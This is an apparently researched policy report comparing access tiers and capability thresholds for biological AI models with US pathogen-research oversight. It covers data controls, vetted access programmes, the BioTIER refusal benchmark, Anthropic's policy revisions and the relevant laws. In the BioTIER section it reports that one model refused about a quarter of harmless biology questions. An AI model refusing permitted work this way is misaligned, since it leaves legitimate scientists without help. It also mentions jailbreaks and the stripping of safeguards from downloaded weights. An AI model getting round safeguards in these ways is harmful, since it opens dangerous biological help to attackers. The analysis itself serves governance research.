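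The controls would apply only to newly created data, because public databases already hold huge numbers of viral sequences and no rule could recall every copy. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when rapid sharing does the most good.

The argument for controlling data is that good biological data are expensive and take skill to produce, while computing power and code are widely available. More than 100 researchers endorsed some form of data control around the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference.

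Some experimental evidence suggests that withholding data makes a model less capable. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors also compared it with a version trained on such viruses, which was better at predicting sequences that neither had been trained on.

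This is good evidence that data matter, but most of it concerns plain sequences, which fall under BDL-1. The strictest controls would cover functional data, which are measurements of what a change in a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data are especially important for dangerous abilities, but acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences, restricting new measurements will achieve much less, because existing sequences are exempt.

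Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system, whose rules would also bind privately funded scientists. The researcher in charge would classify the data before collecting them. A committee would review that classification by a fixed deadline, and researchers could appeal.

The board's hardest job would be writing definitions. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, yet they define their own levels by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They acknowledge the board would have to replace this wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

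### What open science stands to lose

Scientists check each other's work by repeating it, which for a computational model often requires the code, data and weights. Most journals and many funders require authors to share data and tools openly, so a researcher who agrees to restrict a model may have fewer places to publish it. Carter and Butchello want platforms to accept peer review and reproduction as legitimate reasons for access, which answers part of the objection to restricting it. But much of what scientists value in open data is that it allows uses nobody thought to apply for, and their proposal doesn't help with those.

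Tiered access can also delay research. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these problems as the reason they propose deadlines and appeals, but a deadline helps only if the committee has enough staff to meet it.

Tests of legitimacy also favour people at rich, well-known institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria applied by a human reviewer instead of software. But flexibility makes it harder to treat everyone alike, and the reviewer will still know more about some universities than others.

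According to NTI's horizon scan, limiting access to models may make it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do, which complicates decisions about governing them.

Carter and Butchello's best reply is that many biologists can't use an open large model because they can't install it or pay for the computers to run it. A well-designed API would give them more than a free download does. This is a strong argument for hosting tools, but a developer could offer both an API and a free download. Only the risk can justify withholding the download, so it matters that most tools stay in the lower levels.

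### Vetted access to general models

Companies with closed models can change what a model refuses when approved scientists use it, so they don't have to build a separate tool. Anthropic did this when it gave selected life-science professionals Mythos models with looser biology filters than Fable 5's.

OpenAI offers tiered access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported in April 2026 that the first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. In May, OpenAI added sponsored access for groups that build defences against epidemics and extended the model to selected US government and allied partners (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories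 in October.

According to OpenAI's *Request access* page from the research preview, an organisation applying for access had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, name someone responsible for safety, guard against misuse by its own staff, and limit the model to people with an approved need. The person applying also had to show government ID.

A platform using NTI's framework would check each user, while OpenAI approves an organisation and relies on it to choose the users. OpenAI's approach is quicker and probably works well at a large drug company with its own security department, but a careless organisation can let in someone OpenAI would have turned down.

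OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Because the weights are identical, the difference of 15 percentage points in correct answers presumably comes from Astra's higher refusal rate.

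The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8%, so approved customers now face more refusals. OpenAI treats the new model as High in biology and says the model still refuses requests for help with biological weapons. Customers must have a qualified person review its output before it informs an experiment.

Google DeepMind has been less specific about its general models. It plans to work with the UK government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, and Hindustan Times reports that the company will try to provide trusted access to Gemini and its specialised science models.

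### Which questions to refuse, and to whom

A vetted-access programme must distinguish questions that only approved scientists may ask from questions that nobody may ask. The three-set scheme from Marshall and colleagues makes this distinction, and their benchmark, BioTIER, tests how closely models follow it. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the benchmark's 542 questions.

| Set | Questions | Recommended policy |
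|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse everyone, apart from specially vetted people who test the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers also remove material in the first set from their training data. Questions involving select agents carry a separate label, so a developer could block them even for verified scientists.

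Fifty-two models received the questions as an ordinary user would ask them. Models should refuse such a user's questions from the first two sets, which total 398. Refusal rates on these ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless questions (about 34 of 144), while most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude's unnecessary refusals were concentrated on sensitive subjects.

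A developer can apparently make a model refuse more dangerous questions with little effect on how it answers harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous question sets rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions barely changed. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period. Anyone who relies on a published refusal rate therefore needs to know when the test took place.

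BioTIER records whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would help anyone. It also leaves out jailbreaks and long conversations, so a high score doesn't mean a persistent user would fail.

The middle set is the hardest to put into practice. Marshall and colleagues point out that approved users can share their passwords, impostors can fake credentials, and identity checks don't show what someone intends. NTI's level 4 check on the project comes closest to testing intent, but it would be slow if scientists had to repeat it for every new line of work.

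### Models that anyone can download

Model shopping makes all of this less effective, because a person refused by one model can ask another. A single permissive model answered 95% of BioTIER's 398 restricted questions. The open-weight models all had refusal rates in the lower half of the range, and the highest among them was 47.1%.

A company that hosts a model can move it to a stricter tier at any time. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose a tier before release, because released models "cannot be recalled" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). People can also remove the built-in safeguards from weights they have downloaded.

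How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Guerra told RAND that her team had tested several in 2026 and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, which leaves room for a modest gap. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier in general ability by about four months since January, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The article cautions that the estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. Because the estimate covers general ability, the gap in biology could be wider or narrower.

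If the estimate holds for biology, an ability that first appears in a closed model in June could appear in a downloadable model around October. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That is fair in the long run, but it understates the value of a few months' delay, which gives governments time to test the closed model and DNA suppliers time to improve their screening.

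The delay is useful only if someone also examines open-weight models before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* and found that only one met all four of their proposed evaluation practices and most met none.

Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", and that open-source biological tools and data worry her more than proprietary ones. RAND's strategy therefore combines managed access with screening of DNA orders, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to and trace an attack. The measures other than managed access still work against someone who has downloaded a model.

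Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release biological models openly with less concern if access to the most dangerous data were restricted, because nobody could then use those data to extend a released model. This would only work for data that scientists have not yet produced.

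## Who sets the thresholds: companies, legislators and outside testers

NTI's risk levels and the Biosecurity Data Levels are proposals that bind nobody until a funder, journal or government adopts them. AI developers already apply thresholds to general-purpose models, but these are largely thresholds they wrote themselves and follow voluntarily. It matters who writes the threshold, who tests the model, who decides its tier, and who can punish a developer for breaking its own rules.

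| Power | Who holds it in late 2026 | Outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | The developer | The EU and California require a written framework |
| Testing the model | The developer and contractors it chooses | Government institutes test some models |
| Deciding the tier | The developer's executives | No outside tester has a veto |
| Punishing a breach | The European Commission and state authorities, under their own laws | Elsewhere, only damage to the developer's reputation |

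A developer can therefore write its own threshold, run the tests and announce its conclusion. It doesn't have to submit that conclusion to anything like the federal review body planned for pathogen research.

### What Anthropic could rewrite alone

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without outside approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board.

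Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this language and divided the safeguards into two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic does not commit to doing alone.

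Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ a lot on novel weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. For the industry, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which would probably require RAND's Security Level 4. Williams and Freund describe that level in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as protection against theft of the weights by states. Anthropic has not promised to meet the industry standard itself, although it believes the danger calls for it.

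Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. For now, Anthropic judges whether a model is highly capable only by its effect on AI research, so a model could cross both weapons thresholds without triggering either promise. After readers queried the wording, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so.

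### Why it changed, and what critics made of it

The main reason Anthropic gave was that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic had also failed to persuade anyone else with the thresholds. It had hoped to take the evidence to governments and other companies when a model reached one. But quick tests could no longer support a strong argument that the biological risk from its models was low, and could not show that it was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and a RAND report that describes the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

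Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, report another justification. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. The same problem would affect any scheme that attaches heavy consequences to a threshold and lets the developer decide when a model has reached it.

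In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. A companion post by thezvi argues that nothing in the new policy is a commitment. That goes too far, since Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, though it can revise those promises too.

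Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the piece argues that the old policy never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

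Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think a company should be honest about its constraints instead of leaving a promise in place that it won't keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Their case for honesty is persuasive, but the original promise offered little protection. Anthropic dropped it in less than two and a half years, before reaching the capability levels at which keeping it would have been hardest.

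### A threshold that moved two weeks before a verdict

Anthropic also rewrote CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, on 26 May 2026. Two weeks later it announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed the revised threshold.

| | February wording | Wording since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Help the model must give | Significantly help threat actors | Substitute for scarce specialists |
| Example of the attackers | A moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
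| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the new wording, the model must be able to do more, but the weapon can be less destructive. The change matters because Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is very close to the help described in February. The model might therefore have met that part of the old threshold, but it might still have fallen short of the full definition, which required the potential for much greater damage.

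Anthropic said the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". The timing does not show that the company was trying to avoid an awkward finding. Staff may notice the flaws in a definition only when they apply it to a real model. A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would also have required few new protections under the February policy. However, that finding would have made it harder for Anthropic to avoid publicly discussing how far its security fell short of its own recommendation for the industry.

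The company had made a similar late change a year earlier. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained, reasonably, that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. But when the same company writes and applies the rule, an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from a convenient adjustment. The difference would be easier to see if the company froze a threshold for some months before a decision, or published the verdict under both the old and new wordings.

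### What the laws require

Laws in the EU and California now require developers to have a framework, and New York's will from 2027, but none of the three sets the level of biological or cyber ability at which developers must adopt stricter safeguards.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it gives developers of such models extra duties. They can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code's safety and security chapter asks them to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to allow a safety margin. They may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

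The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A developer that signs it therefore has less freedom to leave out one of these risks than it has in a voluntary policy. Anthropic, for example, dropped cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. When it restricted Mythos Preview in April because of the model's cyber ability, the policy had no written cyber threshold.

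Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot punish a developer simply for having a higher threshold than a rival, but it can challenge a framework that fails to meet the Act's requirements.

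California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Anterola and colleagues summarise the law's definition of catastrophic risk as involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition describes the harm to avoid, but developers decide which capabilities would make a model pose that risk. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days.

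Under the California law, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. The California law also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because precise promises are easier to break.

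Anthropic addresses these laws in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Violating its Responsible Scaling Policy therefore does not automatically violate California law, even though the public reads about Anthropic's thresholds in that policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic risk much as California does and also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Audits can reveal that a company ignored its own rules, but an auditor who can only compare a company's conduct with its framework cannot correct a threshold that is too high.

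### An accord and a 90-minute deadline

The US government has relied on voluntary promises and occasional intervention. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally enforceable, so it adds scrutiny but transfers none of the four powers to the government.

The government had already shown in June that it could stop a release. Its order to bar foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and when the department lifted the restrictions, it kept the right to reimpose them. Officials had raised their concerns in informal talks, and there was no established process for deciding whether the safeguards were good enough.

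This was a stronger intervention than any fine under SB 53, but it was not based on a published capability threshold. The developer could not have known in advance which test result would lead to such an order, and outsiders could not check whether officials would treat another company's model the same way. SecureBio fears a similar improvised response to a dangerous biological model, where the evidence would be harder to interpret than it was for cyber.

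### Testers without a veto

Drug regulators can refuse to approve a medicine, but governments have largely not created comparable systems for reviewing AI, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes. Britain's AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models for developers, but neither decides a model's tier.

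Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees as contractors do, and they may know more than contractors about who wants to carry out an attack. But they still need developers to give them access. SecureBio reports that access for outside evaluators varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the tests, and that no rule ensures companies act on the findings.

Contractors are more exposed to pressure because a developer can hire someone else next time. They can also do much of the work without controlling the conclusion. Deloitte, for instance, helped design or grade most of the main biological tests of Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic set the numerical limits for the plan-writing trial and interpreted the results.

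An organisation that reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports must not have a financial interest in the company, and it should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements. However, the February policy required a review only if the report covered a highly capable model and left out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. No Anthropic model met these conditions at the time, though the company was running pilot reviews.

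Even a required review can arrive after the board has seen the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before then but has not promised this. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first. The company then sends it to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. That makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer, but they still don't have to follow a reviewer's advice.

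Employees can also compare the full report with the public version and object if the public version leaves out too much. In July, Anthropic narrowed this group from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing highly sensitive information and the company's growth. The smaller group is still a substantial check on selective publication, though all of its members work for the company.

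SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and to give developers some liability protection if they submit models for testing and fix the problems found. SecureBio makes biological tests, so it could benefit from such a rule, but its argument for standard tests is sound. Comparing two models' scores means little if the testers used different settings or one model refused more of the questions. The liability protection is riskier, because a developer could gain it by passing an easy test unless someone independent sets the standard.

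Virginia is studying a scheme in which developers would voluntarily submit their systems to expert bodies and earn a seal if the systems met safety benchmarks. This would give outsiders some control over the pass mark as well as the test, although a developer that expected to fail could decline to take part.

### Company money and the UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 with £100 million of public money. OpenAI committed contributions worth another £100 million, and Anthropic committed up to the same amount. These contributions consist of computing and model credits, access to restricted models and technical support, according to the government's description in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

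Up to two thirds of the lab's announced resources therefore come from companies whose models raise the risks it will study. The companies are probably giving up less than this figure suggests, because credits can cost a supplier much less than their stated value. The lab may nevertheless depend on them more than the figure suggests, since it cannot use public money to buy access to a restricted model if the developer refuses.

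How much this matters depends on the lab's job. According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which could suggest a role in judging models. The government's text is more limited, describing an independent non-profit organisation that will begin with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Company credits are a fairly small problem for that work, because who paid for the computing doesn't affect whether a vaccine protects people.

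The model credits would be a much larger problem if the lab began to advise on whether Claude or GPT models had crossed a biological threshold. The lab could probably still meet Anthropic's formal conditions for a reviewer, since the credits are not a stake in the company and public money keeps the lab from depending entirely on companies. But its scientists would be judging the suppliers of their main research tools. Publishing the terms of the credits, and guaranteeing that a critical finding could not end them, would reduce the conflict.

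Britain has so far kept model testing mainly at AISI, which is better placed to do it. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, calls AISI the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating advanced models, and reports a large increase in its funding alongside the lab. AISI's programmes also receive company money. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes a £5.6 million contribution from OpenAI to AISI's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million available. That money funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, not AISI's tests of OpenAI's models.

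People also move between the two sides. Reid quotes Matt Clifford praising the new lab. Clifford used to advise the prime minister on AI and now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Such moves bring expertise to both sides, but they also increase the need for clear rules on conflicts of interest.

### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

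The companies could improve least in risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes setting thresholds. Combining the best practices of all twelve would earn only 39% there, compared with 75% for governance. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor is familiar corporate work, but nobody has an established method for translating a biology score into a level of danger. Even so, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

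These grades measure written commitments. A company may test more carefully than its framework requires, or it may ignore the framework. The criteria also follow a risk-management scheme that three of the graders helped to write, so a different group might have weighted them differently. Anthropic's score predates the February rewrite of its framework.

A simpler count by the research organisation METR, which Anterola and colleagues cite, avoids some of this subjectivity. Of twelve published policies, nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Outsiders therefore had no capability threshold to check in three of the policies at the time.

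### Proposals for common tiers

Caputo and colleagues say that governments have left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, which they consider an important political question. They propose standard tiers based on expected harm, perhaps running from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", with safeguards specified for each. Developers would classify a model before training it and again at set points afterwards, including after release. Government institutes would supply information that companies lack about attackers, and surveys of the people at risk could help decide how much danger is tolerable.

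Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum instead of a complete set of tiers. Every developer would use the same measurement procedure and floor, but could adopt a stricter threshold. This would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by defining danger more loosely than its rivals.

Their calculation also takes account of how a developer releases a model:

harm under a given form of release = s × harm under public access

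The multiplier s adjusts a model's expected harm for the form of access. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API, below 1 for managed access, and potentially above 1 for an open-weight model. Suppose a model would add 10 units of expected annual harm under public access, which exceeds the common limit of 5. If vetting users reduced s to 0.2, the expected harm would be 2 units, and the developer could offer managed access to vetted scientists. If releasing the weights raised s to 3, the expected harm would be 30 units, well over the limit.

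This is more sensible than a single threshold for every form of release, but the numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has good measurements of s. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyber risk as illustrative. They found OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold similar enough to harmonise, but found no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They set no numerical floor for biology because the evidence there is too thin.

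A regulator could still standardise biology testing before it had such a number. It could specify the baseline, the participants, the minimum trial size and how to report uncertainty, and require developers to publish results in that form. Anthropic goes further and recommends that third parties, rather than companies like itself, ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

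## AI tiers and life-science tiers compared

Federal agencies can already refuse to fund risky pathogen research, which is the kind of outside decision that Anthropic recommends for AI. The table compares US oversight of life-science research with the tier schemes of the large AI developers.

| | Life-science research in the US | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What is classified | Organisms, laboratories, possession of listed agents, and experiments | Models, usually once they are trained |
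| What triggers a higher tier | A record of serious disease, a place on the select agent list, or an expected dangerous result | A capability threshold that the developer finds crossed or cannot rule out |
| Evidence required | Past infections where there are any; otherwise expert judgement | Written tests, red-teaming and sometimes trials with people |
| Who decides | The investigator and the institution first; the funding agency has the last word on risky experiments | The developer's executives |
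| Sanction | Loss of funding for up to five years; legal penalties under the Select Agent Program | Fines for breaking EU or state law; otherwise damage to reputation |
| Privately funded work | Mostly exempt, unless it uses a select agent or an institution with federal money hosts it | Covered by the developer's own policy, if it has one, and by the EU and state laws |
| Moving down a tier | NIH approves weaker containment; officials can take an agent off the list | The developer decides |

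### The limits of the biosafety analogy

*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* objects that the biosafety levels could list specific pathogens, while the AI Safety Levels had to be speculative. The AI levels are less speculative now that ASL-3 applies to models people use every day, but they still rest on a different kind of evidence. The tuberculosis bacterium has infected laboratory workers, so a committee can check its choice of containment against real cases, whereas a developer has to infer a model's hazards from tests.

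Vaniver's objection is much weaker if an AI model is compared with a modified organism, which has no history of infections either. In its draft biosafety policy, NIH asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for assessing risk, "particularly when agents are being genetically modified". A committee assessing such an organism reasons from related organisms, much as a developer reasons from earlier models. AI tiers therefore have more in common with the review of dual-use experiments than with the biosafety levels that inspired their name.

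AI tiers and life-science tiers also guard against different things. Biosafety equipment protects careful people from accidents, while most AI safeguards in biology are meant to stop malicious users or thieves, so they are closer to the security rules for select agents.

Laboratories can also learn from small accidents. The draft policy would require institutions to publish every incident report on a website, even for incidents too minor to send to NIH. The nearest AI equivalents are successful jailbreaks and failures like the one that left Anthropic's biology filters off for its contractors. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require incident reports, which Anterola and colleagues expect to improve estimates of cyber risk. Such reports would be less informative in biology, because they could show how often safeguards fail but not whether anyone who got past them could have made a weapon.

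Physical samples are easier to control than model weights. A laboratory can count its vials, lock the freezer and destroy what it no longer needs. Someone who steals a vial needs skill and equipment to grow more of the organism, while someone who steals weights has a perfect copy of the model and needs only computers to run it. The difference is smaller for viruses, because a skilled team can rebuild some of them from a published genetic sequence, which is as easy to copy as a model.

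A biosafety committee currently needs NIH's approval to lower the containment level of any project. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), the agency would keep this rule for first requests involving organisms in risk groups 3 and 4. Local committees would decide about group 2 organisms and any group 3 or 4 organism that NIH had already approved for lower containment. By contrast, Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to narrow Fable 5's biology filters two months after release.

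An AI regulator could use precedent in the same way, requiring a developer to get outside agreement the first time it moves a type of model down a tier, then letting it treat similar models the same way. However, similarity is harder to judge between models than between samples of one viral strain, which are nearly identical, because two models with the same test scores may differ in ways the tests miss. A developer also cannot reverse its decision after publishing a model's weights, whereas a laboratory can return to stricter containment.

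### Review before the work or after it

The U.S. government requires everyone responsible for a life-science project to review it and attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories before funding or work can proceed. AI developers usually run their decisive tests after they have built a model.

Testing a finished model gives better evidence than predicting the result of an experiment. But once a model is finished, the developer has already paid for the training, employees may be using the model, and a thief could copy it. A scientist whose proposal is rejected loses some months of preparation, whereas a developer that holds back a finished model loses the income it expected from the model, which gives it a strong reason to interpret the tests generously.

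Classifying models before training, as Caputo and colleagues propose, would reduce that pressure. The classification could only be provisional, because developers cannot predict test results precisely. A developer could still agree in advance which safeguards it would apply if the model turned out as capable as expected. Anthropic did roughly this before Claude Opus 4.

### Grant conditions and company policies

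US pathogen rules rely mainly on the government's power to withhold funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (May 2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties. The Select Agent Program is a partial exception, but outside it, privately funded research generally has no federal oversight. The July 2026 policy did not change this.

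Withholding grants works on universities because they depend on federal money, but it would do little to a company that earns billions of dollars from its models. The government would have more influence over such a company as a customer if it adopted SecureBio's proposal to require independent tests of the models it buys.

A country can also regulate research by statute. China's Biosecurity Law requires risk classification of biotechnology research and allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). The paper also describes China's 2026 AI ethics measures, which require institutional ethics committees and tiered review. A fine can deter a company that has never applied for a grant, though the effect depends on enforcement.

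In the US, life-science tiers and AI tiers leave different groups uncovered. A privately funded start-up can do pathogen research that the government would not fund at a university. In AI, the big private companies have tiers, while the university groups that publish biological tools usually have none.

### Doubt, vague wording and self-assessment

Both systems impose restrictions because experts expect harm, before anyone has been hurt. Both also sometimes place the burden of proof on showing that a restriction doesn't apply. The government will fund potential gain-of-function research only after reviewers conclude that it falls outside the prohibited category. Anthropic treats a new model as CB-1 unless the company has compelling evidence to the contrary.

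If doubts remain about an experiment, the scientist loses the funding, whereas Anthropic still sells a model it has doubts about, with filters added. Wrongly designating a model may deny legitimate users some answers, but wrongly prohibiting an experiment can end a line of vaccine research. A developer can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government should need for a ban.

Neither system has precise thresholds. The pathogen policy depends on phrases such as "non-trivial likelihood", and Anthropic's February wording of CB-2 depended on whether a model could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that this wording, taken at face value, applied to Opus 4.7 and "many models already". Anthropic called this a very literal reading that missed the risks it cared about, judged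 that the model had not crossed CB-2, and said it would probably revise the text.

Vague wording has opposite effects in the two systems because different people interpret it. Scientists covered by the pathogen policy can't reinterpret the government's definition themselves, and the penalties give them a reason to avoid research that comes close to it. Anthropic both writes and interprets its own threshold, so it can decide that the wording doesn't mean what it appears to mean, though its reading of CB-2 may well have been right.

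The AI and life-science systems both begin with self-assessment by the developers or investigators who want to proceed. They know their own work best, but they also have a conflict of interest. The pathogen policy adds audits by the federal review body.

Audits deter false attestations more when the body checks a larger share of filings. Suppose an investigator files four false attestations in a year. If the body audits a random 25% of filings, the most the policy allows, the chance that it picks at least one of the four is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If it audits 2%, the chance is about 8%.

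Auditing would be easier for general-purpose AI than for life-science research. Universities submit far too many research proposals for one body to check them all, but only a few companies release the most capable general models, so a government institute could examine every one. Biological AI tools are more like research proposals, because many small groups produce them.

### Capabilities of concern

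Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, propose using experience with dual-use research to decide what to test AI models for. They start from the kinds of experiment that scientists and US policymakers have identified as risky, such as making a virus more transmissible. For each kind, they describe a corresponding model ability, which they call a capability of concern.

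Evaluators would then turn each capability into a standard test suited to the type of model. A chatbot might answer questions, while a model of genomes would do a computational task. Developers and governments would set in advance the level of ability they consider unacceptable and link it to safeguards. These could include removing dangerous training data, restricting access, or sending the model to the government for a risk-benefit assessment. The first tests would cover abilities that could contribute to a pandemic in people or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants.

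Pannu and colleagues avoid lists of pathogens. Lists work well for controlling whole organisms, but biotechnology can combine parts of several organisms, and a model may help with a pathogen that nobody has listed. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) praises the July policy's case-by-case review for a similar reason.

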